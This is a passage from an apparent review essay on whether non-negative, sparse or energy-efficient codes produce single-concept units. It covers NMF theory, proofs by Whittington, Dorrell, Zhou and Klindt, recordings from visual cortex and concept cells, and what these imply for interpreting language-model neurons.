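| Natural images, ON and OFF | none | round blobs |
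| Natural images, ON and OFF | activities, 0.85 | oriented edges |

The last row supports the argument from cortex. Like Olshausen and Field's signed units, the non-negative units learned edges, but only when their activity was sparse.

The result in the fourth row is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction about language models. Plain NMF had found parts in the same faces, but forcing the activities to be sparser eliminated those parts. A unit would reach a sparseness of 0.8 over 2,429 faces if it were equally active for about 114 of them and silent for the rest. With 49 such units, an average of only 2.3 would be active per face, and two or three patterns can rebuild a face only if each covers much of it. Hoyer gives the same explanation, that each coefficient has to represent more of the image, and compares the outcome to vector quantization.

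Sparser activity produced larger units in both cases: edges instead of blobs in natural images, and whole faces instead of parts such as noses in aligned portraits, which all have the same layout. Whether the larger unit is the one we want depends on what recurs in the data. By the same logic, a penalty on activity in a language model could favour units for whole recurring phrases or situations over units for the concepts within them.

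Limiting each pattern to a few pixels recovered the parts in the less well-aligned faces. This result is partly built in, because such patterns are bound to be local, but they did not have to look like parts of a face. Finding local patterns also doesn't work equally well for all images. Li and colleagues had designed a version of NMF that finds local features in the ORL faces, but it did not produce oriented edges when Hoyer ran it on natural images.

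Hoyer, Hyvärinen and a third colleague were later less sure that non-negativity matters. They describe a model with a further layer of units that combine the outputs of complex cells, which are V1 neurons that tolerate small shifts in an edge's position. They at first required these units to be non-negative, but dropped the requirement after finding that it had little effect on the results. They add that a negative value need not be meaningless, because it can often mean that a feature is present less strongly than some baseline.

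### When the factorization finds the true parts

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), asked when the factorization is unique. They treated each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The images that a dictionary can build with non-negative activities fill a cone whose edges are the dictionary's patterns. A dictionary fits the data exactly if every image lies in its cone. If only one cone fits, and some true set of parts generated the images, NMF must find those parts.

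Non-negative activities alone never give a unique answer, because any cone that contains the data fits inside a wider one. Requiring non-negative patterns as well sets an outer limit, since the cone can't extend to negative pixel values, but the answer can be unique only if the data reach that limit. For example, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) can build two images with pixel values (1, 3) and (3, 1), but so can (1, 4) and (4, 1) and infinitely many other pairs. There are many solutions whenever every pixel of every image is brighter than some minimum above zero.

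The way Lee and Seung prepared the faces may have helped here. They scaled each photograph so that the mean and standard deviation of its pixels were both 0.25, then set every negative value to zero, which turned any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the photograph's average black.

Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorization is unique, apart from the order and scale of the patterns, if the data meet three conditions:

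1. Each image is a sum of non-negative patterns with non-negative weights. A pattern is one part in one position, such as a left arm raised.
2. Each pattern has a pixel of its own, which is lit when that pattern is present and which no other pattern lights. This condition is known as separability.
3. The data contain every combination of the parts' positions.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. NMF found parts in Lee and Seung's face images, which certainly did not include every combination of eyes, noses and mouths. Poor alignment plausibly makes NMF worse at finding parts because it violates separability. If noses appear at different heights in different photographs, a pixel that shows a nose in one may show a lip in another.

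To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 pictures of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso breaks the theory's conditions because it is in every picture. Each picture shows exactly four of the 16 limb patterns, so the algorithm can add a quarter of the torso to every pattern and still rebuild all the pictures.

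### Do texts meet the conditions?

Word counts satisfy the first condition fairly well, since they cannot be negative and an article on two topics contains words from both. But counts ignore word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same counts. A language model has to distinguish the two, and it need not do so by adding up non-negative parts.

In text, separability requires each topic to have an anchor word, one that hardly ever occurs outside it. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) gives "soccer" as an anchor for sports, and *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. An anchor need not appear in every document on its topic. *Learning Topic Models* presents the assumption as natural because a vocabulary contains far more words than there are topics. That argument becomes less convincing as topics get finer. An anchor for irony,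 or for the second item in a list, is much harder to think of than one for sports.

Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, object that real topics are correlated and share keywords, which easily violates separability. They use a weaker condition, which requires only that the documents' mixtures of topics be sufficiently spread out. The topics are then unique if we also choose the most compact set that can account for the documents. Anchor words therefore help but aren't essential, as long as something besides non-negativity narrows the choice.

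No collection of texts comes close to meeting the third condition, because 200 topics that could each be present or absent would give about 10^60 combinations. But for each pattern, the proof needs only enough varied examples in which that pattern is absent, and most documents lack most topics. Patterns that are present in every example, like the swimmer's torso, are a bigger problem. Very common words are an example in text, and Lee and Seung had removed 430 of them before they started.

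The activations inside a language model fit the theory less well than word counts do, because both the activations and the output weights often include negative values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that classical NMF is unsuitable for such data. Researchers mostly use semi-NMF instead, which keeps the activities non-negative but allows negative entries in the patterns.

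In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used semi-NMF to break the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small into patterns, each a weighted group of neurons. They had another model describe what each pattern responded to and write sentences with and without that concept. More than three quarters of the patterns responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept. That test is easy to pass, but the patterns also outperformed sparse autoencoders when used to push the models' output towards a concept. Sparse autoencoders, the more usual tool for this purpose, are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units.

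Donoho and Stodden's argument about ever wider cones applies directly to semi-NMF. When the patterns may be negative, nothing limits how wide the cone can be, so requiring non-negative activities does not determine which dictionary is right. Shafran and colleagues also kept only the largest entries of each pattern and set the rest to zero, much as Hoyer had limited the patterns for faces, so non-negative activity alone cannot explain their success. Their interpretable units were groups of neurons rather than single neurons. The patterns for different weekdays shared a core group, and each weekday had a few neurons of its own that promoted or suppressed that day.

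## Proofs that non-negativity and an energy cost separate the sources

If the only constraint is that activity is non-negative, many dictionaries can fit the data equally well, as Donoho and Stodden illustrate with ever wider cones. Since 2022, theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, also penalizing activity selects a dictionary with one unit per source. An example with just two on-off sources shows how this works.

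### Dog and car, dog and animal

Suppose a picture can contain a dog, a car, both or neither. Each appears independently in 10% of the pictures. One code has a unit for the dog and a unit for the car. A second code rotates the first by 45 degrees, so one unit's activity is (dog + car)/√2 and the other's is (dog − car)/√2. Either code is enough to recover both sources. For each kind of picture, the table gives the two units' activities and the energy cost, here the sum of the squared activities.

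| Picture | Share | One unit per source | Mixture, signs allowed | Mixture with an offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | (0, 0), cost 0 | (0, 0), cost 0 | (0, 0.71), cost 0.5 |
| Dog only | 9% | (1, 0), cost 1 | (0.71, 0.71), cost 1 | (0.71, 1.41), cost 2.5 |
| Car only | 9% | (0, 1), cost 1 | (0.71, −0.71), cost 1 | (0.71, 0), cost 0.5 |
| Both | 1% | (1, 1), cost 2 | (1.41, 0), cost 2 | (1.41, 0.71), cost 2.5 |
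| Average cost | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If activity can be negative, both codes use the same energy, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. But the difference unit falls to −0.71 when a picture contains only a car. To stay non-negative, it needs a constant offset of 0.71, which uses energy even in the 81% of pictures that contain neither source. Those empty pictures account for more than half of the 0.70 energy total. A unit that follows one source needs no offset, because its activity is already zero when the source is absent.

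The advantage of one unit per source disappears when one source implies the other. In this example, "animal" replaces the car and applies to 20% of the pictures, including every picture of a dog. The unit (animal − dog)/√2 can no longer go negative, because "dog" never applies without "animal". The mixture therefore needs no offset, and both codes have an energy cost of 0.30.

Another code uses even less energy, with one unit for dogs and one for animals other than dogs. Each unit uses 0.10, for a total of 0.20, because no picture activates both. This code needs larger readout weights, since a later layer has to add the two units to detect an animal. The second unit also mixes the two original sources, as animal minus dog. Nested concepts like these are common in language, and sparse autoencoders show a related fault called feature absorption.

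### Independent sources

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general result for independent sources. In their first theorem, every source has mean zero, the same variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The activity of unit j is a weighted sum of the sources plus an offset, with weight M_jk on source k. No activity may be negative, and the variances of the units must add up to a constant C, so the code cannot simply go silent. With the smallest offsets that keep activity non-negative, the average energy is

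(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|.

The first term is the same for every code, and the second comes from the offsets. Independent sources can all take their worst values at once, so unit j needs an offset equal to a times the sum of its absolute weights. Squaring that sum produces a term for every pair of sources that the unit mixes. The energy is lowest when all these terms are zero, meaning no unit has weight on more than one source.

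This theorem does not guarantee that the code represents every source, since a single unit that responds to one source also reaches the minimum. A second theorem adds this requirement by making a linear readout of the units exactly reproduce the network's input x = De, a linear mixture of the sources e. The proof assumes that the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long, that the sum of the squared readout weights is fixed, and that activity is non-negative and linear in the sources. Under these assumptions, the code with the lowest energy cost has at least one unit for every source, and no unit responds to more than one source.

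Whittington and colleagues also trained small networks on six uniformly distributed sources. The units separated the sources only when training combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. In networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the sources if the input was a linear mixture of them. When the researchers cubed the input values, only the later layers separated the sources.

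A penalty on the absolute value of activity did not separate the sources in these networks, although Olshausen and Field had recovered their artificial sources with a sparseness penalty. The difference is probably due to how dense the sources are. For two sources spread evenly between −1 and 1, signed units that follow one source each have a total average absolute activity of 1.00, while the 45-degree mixture has 0.94, so the penalty favours mixing. For the dog and the car, which are usually absent, the figures are 0.20 and 0.27, so the penalty favours separate units even when activity can be negative. Non-negativity and an energy cost are therefore needed only when the sources are dense.

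### Which combinations of sources occur

Concepts in text are rarely independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for separating the sources in a network that has more units than sources and must reconstruct the sources perfectly. The network's units are again non-negative weighted sums with offsets, and it minimizes the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

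To state the condition, subtract the mean from each source, and reverse the sign of any source whose lowest value is further from zero than its highest. Call the result s̄. The best code has one source per unit if and only if every mixture w of two or more sources satisfies

(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k cov(s_j, s_k) > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)².

Here "min" is the lowest value anywhere in the data, and "cov" is the covariance, which is positive for sources that tend to occur together. Apart from a term that both sides share, the left side is the energy of one mixed unit, and the right side is the energy of separate units that carry the same sources in the same amounts.

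For the independent dog and car, the mixture "dog minus car" gives 1 on the left side of the condition and 0.02 on the right, so separate units use less energy. For the nested pair, "animal minus dog" gives −0.15 on the left and 0.05 on the right. The condition fails, so for every λ the best code mixes dog and animal to some degree. A high penalty on weights makes the mixing slight but cannot remove it, because a small departure from the one-source code lowers the activity penalty and leaves the weight penalty almost unchanged.

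The condition always holds if each source can reach its lowest value both when any other source is at its lowest and when that other source is at its highest. On a graph of two sources, these combinations are corners, and the sources can be correlated as long as the data reach them. For the sources "dog" and "animal", the corner with a dog and no animal is empty. If a toy dog counts as a dog but not as an animal, one picture of a toy dog would fill that corner and make separate units optimal. One picture can have this effect only because the theorem requires perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations no longer affected the code.

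In pairs of data sets that differed by a single point, the best code changed from separate to mixed units, as the condition predicted. The researchers also trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, the network received an image with one lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. The hidden units separated region from position when all combinations occurred. Removing combinations at the corners made the units mix the two, but removing those on the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners occupied caused less mixing than missing corners did.

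The same idea may explain two conflicting recordings from rodents. Grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position, shifted their firing towards rewards in one experiment but kept a purely spatial code in another. In the first experiment, the rewards stayed at fixed places for a day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals also searched for randomly placed food. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on versions of the two situations and found the same difference between them as in the grid cells.

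They also warn that a unit that follows one object can appear to follow several. Their networks tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would have thought the units for the third responded to a mixture of those two. Likewise, a language model's neuron may look polysemantic because its concept is missing from the researcher's list.

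These results assume that the network receives the sources themselves or a mixture that keeps them at right angles. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to any linear mixture from which the sources can be recovered. If two sources enter the network in similar directions, the cost on weights pushes their codes together. This can make the best code mix sources that it would otherwise separate or, occasionally, separate sources that it would otherwise mix. In a language model, related words such as "dog" and "wolf" are likely to enter in similar directions.

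### A mixed code at half the energy

The original version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem omitted the requirement that activity be linear in the sources. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the corrected version includes a counterexample that shows why linearity is needed.

In one example, two sources, e_1 and e_2, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. One pair of units carries the positive and negative parts of (e_1 + e_2)/√2, and another pair does the same for (e_1 − e_2)/√2. Each unit mixes both sources, but none needs an offset, because a unit that would go below zero stays at zero and its partner represents the value instead. The average energy is 2/3, half the 4/3 needed by the best linear code with the same number of units and the same readout cost.

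Splitting each source into its own positive and negative units, like Hoyer's ON and OFF channels, also has an energy cost of 2/3, so the cost is the same for one-source pairs and mixed pairs. This weakens the argument for language models, because a ReLU neuron can compute this kind of one-sided activity.

The mixed code does worse with the dog and the car because it needs three units, one for the sum and two for the parts of the difference, while the one-source code needs two. Both codes have an activity cost of 0.20, but the mixed code's squared readout weights add up to 3 instead of 2. *Convex Efficient Coding* contains a related result, that splitting a single variable into ON and OFF units is efficient for dense variables but not for sparse ones. So with sparse sources, the one-source code keeps an advantage in units and weights even when it has lost its advantage in activity.

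### Two accounts of where labels come from

Zhou and Klindt start from a classifier, which is closer to a language model than a network that reconstructs its input is. A classifier assigns a probability to each of several labels, much as a language model assigns one to every possible next token. In both, a layer computes a score for each label or token as a weighted sum of the units, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

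The proofs cover two ways in which the data could arise. In the generative model, the label comes first and determines how strong each source is likely to be, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. The sources are non-negative and follow exponential distributions, so they are usually small and occasionally large. In the discriminative model, the sources come first and an observer then assigns the label. The label may depend on the sources only through a smaller set of measurements, A*z, where z lists the sources and A* is a matrix. In both models, an unknown but invertible function turns the sources into the network's input.

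The results depend on the number of sources n, the number of units m, and the effective number of sources n′, which is how many independent combinations of sources affect the label.

| Theorem | Data model | Capacity | Result for the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | either | m ≥ n′ | The part that affects the labels is linear in the sources |
| 4.2 | either | m < n′ | Generally not linear in the sources |
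| 4.3 | generative | m = n = n′ | One source per unit, given non-negativity, fixed variance and an energy cost |
| 4.4 | discriminative | m ≥ n′ | Units may mix sources, but sparse sources are recoverable |

Theorem 4.1 holds because, under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is the difference between their scores. In the data, that difference is a weighted sum of the sources. A network that predicts the right probabilities must reproduce it with a weighted sum of its units, so the units must encode the relevant sources linearly, however complicated the input is. This does not separate the sources, because a unit for "dog plus car" and another for "car" would work as well as separate units for "dog" and "car".

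The proof of Theorem 4.3 narrows this down to one source per unit, and each of its conditions has a specific job.

When there are exactly as many units as sources, the whole code has to be linear, because no pattern of activity can cancel in the readout. With spare units, some patterns do cancel, and they can take any form without affecting the labels. In the three-unit code for dog and car, for example, the units for the two parts of the difference share a component that cancels when the readout subtracts one from the other.

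Because the sources are non-negative, every weight in a non-negative code must be zero or positive. If a unit had a negative weight on "dog", its activity would fall below zero for an input that contained almost nothing but a dog. If sources could be negative, even a unit with a positive weight on one source would sometimes have negative activity.

Like Olshausen and Field's rescaling, the fixed variance stops the network from reducing its energy use merely by shrinking its activities and enlarging the readout weights to match. Without it, no code would use the least energy. Zhou and Klindt fix the variance within each label, averaged over the labels.

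The final choice of code depends on the energy cost. When a unit adds two sources, its squared activity includes an extra term, proportional to the product of the sources, which is positive on average because the sources are. The energy is therefore lowest when no unit adds two sources. Since the code must still represent every source, each one gets its own unit.

The theorem also assumes that all labels are equally common, that the sources are independent once the label is known, and that the sources' distribution has the same entropy for every label. Sparsity matters less than the paper's title, *Complete or Sparse*, might suggest. An exponential variable is practically never exactly zero, and the last step relies on the sources being positive but doesn't require them to be rare.

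### Too few units, and compressed sources

If there are fewer units than effective sources, a linear code must map some combinations of sources to zero. For those inputs, it predicts every label with equal probability, whatever the correct one is. In Theorem 4.2, Zhou and Klindt show that a nonlinear code can generally do better. The theorem does not describe that code, so it does not establish how many concepts each unit responds to.

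Theorem 4.4 applies when the sources outnumber the measurements that affect the label but only a few sources are active at once. It draws on compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few weighted sums. For example, three sources might drive two units in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Activities of 0.5 and 0.5 could then come from the first two sources together or from the third alone. If at most one source is active at a time, only the third fits.

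In general, if at most k sources are active, two different inputs can differ in at most 2k sources. To distinguish them, the measurements must not map any such difference to zero, a requirement called the spark condition. Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained network's code loses exactly the same information as the measurements A*, so it also distinguishes all such inputs. Each input then has a single explanation with at most k sources. A practical algorithm needs a somewhat stronger condition to guarantee that it finds that explanation.

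In this case, the units may all be mixtures of sources. The sources can be recovered only by a further step of sparse coding, which researchers perform with sparse autoencoders. Zhou and Klindt's theory therefore predicts single-concept units under one set of conditions and polysemantic units under another.

### What the simulations found

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorems mostly on artificial data, but they also compared units across trained models and macaque cortex. They received a research grant for the work from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used its research agent, Silico.

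The experiment on the one-source result used five sources, 100 labels and five units, and compared a ReLU output with a linear output that could be negative. Axis alignment was the average correlation between each source and its matched unit, with a different unit for each source, so 1 means one source per unit. All the networks learned the sources almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only those with a ReLU output and non-negative exponential sources moved towards one source per unit, and they did so slowly. After a million updates, three of ten runs had an alignment of at least 0.90.

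Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, made a large difference. At the strongest setting, all ten runs passed 0.90, typically after about 134,000 updates. This is probably because a penalty on weights favours codes in which the sources have directions at right angles. Directions with only non-negative entries can be at right angles only if no unit responds to more than one source.

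Zhou and Klindt then kept the strongest weight decay and changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Axis alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Sources correlated at 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Gamma or Weibull distributions instead of exponential | 0.99 or 0.98 |
| Log-normal distribution | 0.67 |
| Entropy differs between labels, readout without offsets | 0.66 |
| Entropy differs between labels, readout with offsets | 0.96 |
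| Sign of each source reversed 10% of the time | 0.77 |
| Sign of each source reversed 50% of the time | 0.05 |
| Leaky ReLU, which lets through small negative values | 0.99 |
| Linear output | 0.97 |
| No weight decay | 0.83 |

Giving the sources random signs destroyed the alignment, but letting the units take negative values barely reduced it. This is encouraging for the prediction about language models, whose gated neurons can be negative, provided that concepts are either present or absent, never negative.

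However, the theorem does not explain why the linear output did so well. Rotating the axes of a linear code and adjusting the readout to match changes neither the predictions nor the sum of the squared weights, so a cost on squared weights cannot favour any particular axes. A plausible cause is Adam, the optimizer that Zhou and Klindt used, which rescales the update of each weight separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites earlier work that traced preferred axes in the residual stream of transformers to the same feature of Adam. If that is the cause here too, some single-source units would result from the training method and not from an efficient code.

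The test with correlated sources does not cover nested concepts. It made some combinations of sources rarer but left all of them possible, which should do little harm under Dorrell and colleagues' condition. A fairer test for language would make some combinations impossible.

To study codes with too few units, Zhou and Klindt fixed the effective number of sources at eight and varied the number of units from two to ten. With two, four or six units, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one. With eight or ten, both predicted them almost perfectly.

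The test with compressed sources used 16 sources and eight units, with one to three sources active at a time. An ordinary linear readout recovered only about half of the variance in the sources. Sparse inference given the mapping from sources to units recovered them almost perfectly. A method that learned the dictionary from the activations alone, as a sparse autoencoder must, reached an alignment of about 0.86 with one active source and did markedly worse with two or three. Theorem 4.4 guarantees that the sources are recoverable, but finding the right dictionary is a harder problem, and a passage of text probably involves far more than three concepts at once.

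### The theorem applied to a transformer

The softmax layer in Zhou and Klindt's model takes the non-negative units directly as input, whereas a transformer's takes the final state of the residual stream after normalization. The stream's entries can be positive or negative, so the argument that every weight is non-negative fails. At most, Theorem 4.1 could apply, in which case the stream would represent the relevant sources linearly without giving each its own entry.

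The MLP neurons are a more natural place to look for single-concept units than the stream, which fails the non-negativity condition, but their activity reaches the softmax only through the stream. An MLP block also usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so many patterns of neuron activity must cancel in the stream. Theorem 4.3 rules out such cancellation by requiring equal numbers, so the neurons fail the condition on capacity.

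Transformers are not normally trained with an explicit penalty on activity either. Training usually includes weight decay, but Dorrell and colleagues compare that to the penalty on weights in their theory, not the one on activity. In their proof, the weight penalty is equally low for every code that keeps the sources at right angles, including mixed codes, so only the activity penalty distinguishes between them.

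Weight decay affects the size of activations. When McClendon and colleagues removed it partway through training a small transformer, the typical size of entries in the residual stream kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% over the same period, even at a constant learning rate. Yet a few entries in trained transformers remain hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Each block normalizes the stream before using it, so the block's computation depends much more on the stream's direction than on its size. Large activity is therefore penalized only weakly.

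Normalization also weakens the link between weights and activity. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) explains that shrinking the weights that feed a normalization step leaves the normalized activations almost unchanged, so the penalty can keep shrinking those weights without reducing the code's energy use or making it sparser. Other accounts of weight decay in language models do not treat it as an energy budget. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports an argument that, when a model sees its training data only once, weight decay mainly raises the effective learning rate and prevents numerical failures. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay makes representations more linearly separable, but a layer of mixed units can also have that property.

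The remaining condition concerns the number of concepts. Whittington and colleagues point out that their theory requires a neuron only for each concept that a later stage reads out. In a transformer, different layers could handle different concepts, which would reduce the number that any one layer needs. Nobody knows that number, but the softmax computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens or more from a stream with only hundreds or thousands of entries, and the tokens are a small part of what a model has to distinguish. If the concepts that matter to a layer outnumber its units, Theorem 4.3 no longer applies and mixed units become likely, as in superposition.

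## What recordings from the brain show

Recordings support the assumption that V1 uses a sparse code, although researchers disagree about whether the cortex actively maintains this sparseness. Neurons that each track a single source are easier to find in some brain areas than in others.

### How sparse V1 is

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey kept its gaze on one spot while a movie imitated the input the neuron would receive if the animal were looking around a photograph. The smallest version covered only the region where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. The largest was four times as wide and also covered the area around that region.

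Vinje and Gallant measured lifetime sparseness with the formula for S given earlier. The average rose from 41% for the smallest movies to 52%, 61% and 62% as the movies got larger, and one neuron's sparseness rose from 16% to 53%. When the surroundings changed a response, they reduced it about 4.5 times as often as they increased it, which resembles the competition between units in Olshausen and Field's model. The neurons' responses also became less alike. If we treat each neuron's responses to the movie as a list of numbers, the average angle between two neurons' lists grew from 51 to 67 degrees, where 90 means the two never fired to the same frames.

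Some of this sparseness comes from timing, because V1 neurons fire in a burst after each eye movement and then fire less. Averaging over each pause between eye movements lowered the scores to between 23% and 45%, but larger movies still gave higher scores. In 22 neurons, artificial sequences of gratings produced about as much sparseness as the natural movies, which is harder to reconcile with the theory that the code suits natural scenes in particular. Vinje and Gallant suggest that the oriented detail in both kinds of stimulus may explain the similarity.

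A neuron can also score 62% while responding to many of the frames. One that fired equally on 38% of them and stayed silent on the rest would get that score. Tang and colleagues' figure of about 0.5% seems far sparser, but it counts only strong responses.

The weaker responses carry information too. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell from the neurons' activity which of the 2,250 images a monkey was seeing. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. With all but the strongest 0.5% of responses set to zero, it was still right 28% and 21% of the time. But it needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other to reach 99% of its full performance. V1 is therefore sparse in roughly the same loose sense as the language models described earlier.

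### Does the cortex make its activity sparser?

Any population of selective neurons scores high on measures of sparseness, whether or not the brain is minimizing activity. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore looked at how sparseness changes. They first trained a sparse coding model with 48 units on natural images. Its activity became sparser as it learned, and less sparse when they weakened the connections through which the units compete.

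If V1 works like the model, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. It should also become less sparse under isoflurane, an anaesthetic that at low doses disrupts signals within the cortex but leaves the visual input mostly intact. Berkes and colleagues found instead that activity became less sparse with visual experience and sparser under isoflurane.

| Animals | Comparison | Expected change in sparseness | Observed change |
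|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film | From eye opening, at about 29 days, to 151 days | Rise with age | Fall with age |
| 3 rats watching a walk through woods | Awake, then four depths of anaesthesia | Fall with dose | Rise with dose |

Berkes and colleagues concluded that the high sparseness in earlier studies was mostly a by-product of selective neurons, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia. Anaesthesia cannot explain Vinje and Gallant's result, since their monkeys were awake. Each electrode in the ferrets and rats also picked up several cells at once, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between conditions, but that holds only if the electrodes picked up a similar number of cells in each condition.

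Joel Zylberberg and Michael DeWeese replied to the ferret result in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. They started their network, SAILnet, with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, so its activity was initially sparser than its eventual level. Sparseness fell during learning, but the network still learned realistic receptive fields and ended with a fairly sparse code. Olshausen and Field's original program behaved similarly when its initial patterns were faint. The ferret result therefore does not refute sparse coding, but if the theory allows sparseness to move in either direction, a rise would not have been strong evidence for it either.

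The starting point cannot explain the result in adult rats. Isoflurane reduces firing overall, which might explain part of the result, because lower firing can raise S without any competition between neurons. For example, the responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an S of 0.22, and subtracting 1 from each raises it to 0.48. However, Berkes and colleagues also found a rise in the share of units below a threshold, a measure that they say is unaffected by such a shift. The rat result remains a problem for the idea that connections within the cortex serve mainly to make its activity sparse.

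### Many dimensions, but not one per neuron

Large recordings can also show how much neurons duplicate one another. If neurons varied independently and by equal amounts, the variance would be spread evenly over the principal components of their activity. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, tested this by recording about 10,000 V1 neurons in awake mice shown 2,800 images. The variance of the nth component fell as 1/n, so the tenth component had a tenth of the variance of the first. The pattern persisted after they removed the similar fall-off in the images.

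Stringer and colleagues interpreted this as a compromise. Spreading the variance evenly across dimensions would carry the most information, but similar images could then produce very different activity. A smooth code requires the variance to fall at least about as fast as 1/n, so V1 seemed to use as many dimensions as a smooth code allows.

Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, analysed the same recordings with a method designed to be less biased by noise. They found that the later components fall off faster than 1/n, which makes the code substantially lower-dimensional. In their 2024 draft, about ten components accounted for roughly 30% of the variation. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applied another method to these data and supported the high-dimensional account, estimating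 about 150 dimensions. The estimate fell to about 15 for a random 32 of the images, so it depends heavily on what the animals see. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar 1/n pattern in macaque V1, but from only 166 neurons.

None of these estimates shows whether a neuron follows one source. Rotating the code for dog and car by 45 degrees changes what each unit responds to but not the variances of the principal components. A code with one source per neuron could produce the 1/n pattern if some sources varied much more than others.

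Pospisil and Pillow also found that the main components encoded visual features far more reliably than single neurons did, and that models of V1 predicted the components more than 25% better. Each component pools thousands of neurons, which averages out noise and may explain part of the advantage. Still, individual neurons do not seem to be the easiest units to interpret in mouse V1.

### Concept cells

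The most famous single-concept neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. This region lies outside sensory cortex, receives information that sensory areas have already processed, and is essential for forming memories. Researchers can record single neurons there because some patients have electrodes in the brain for clinical reasons, as *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes.

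In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported what became known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron. It fired when a patient saw any of seven pictures of the actress, but not for 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a similar neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. A photograph and a spoken name share no visual pattern, so the neuron must respond to something more abstract.

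Even these neurons are not perfectly selective. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* points out that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to both a spider and a snake. The members of each pair are related, so these neurons are more like the Titanic neuron in Qwen3-32B than like the image-model neuron for cat faces and cars.

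A short list of pictures is also a weak test of selectivity. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and a neuron responds to a random 1% of them. The chance that it responds to none of 80 random pictures is 0.99^80, or about 45%. A neuron that responds to 100 unrelated concepts could therefore easily seem to respond to only one.

Requiring a unit to respond to a concept's written name as well as its picture is a stricter test of abstraction. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name. The study also notes that a unit that didn't respond might have responded to a concept that wasn't tested. By the same reasoning, a unit that responded to one picture might have responded to others outside the set.

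Concept cells show that a brain can have highly selective and abstract neurons, but efficient sensory coding may not be the reason. Berkes and colleagues list greater storage capacity in associative memory among the proposed benefits of sparse activity. In a region devoted to memory, that benefit could explain selective neurons without any pressure to encode images efficiently.

### Face neurons and mixed selectivity

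Irina Higgins and colleagues found closer support for the prediction in inferotemporal cortex, a sensory area that handles the later stages of object recognition. In a 2021 paper, they compared neurons that respond to faces in macaques with the units of a β-VAE, a network that learns to rebuild images from a few units that training pushes towards independence. Some of these units followed recognizable properties of a face, such as age or gender. Single neurons matched single units of the β-VAE better than they matched single units of several other models. Zhou and Klindt cite this result as a case of one-to-one correspondence.

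The match supports the idea that neurons separate sources, but it is weaker evidence about why they do. A β-VAE's units can be negative, and nothing in its training pushes them to be mostly silent. Its training does penalize the square of their average activity, much like the energy penalty in Whittington and colleagues' theorems. The results therefore fit an account based on independent factors and low energy use at least as well as one based on sparse, non-negative activity.

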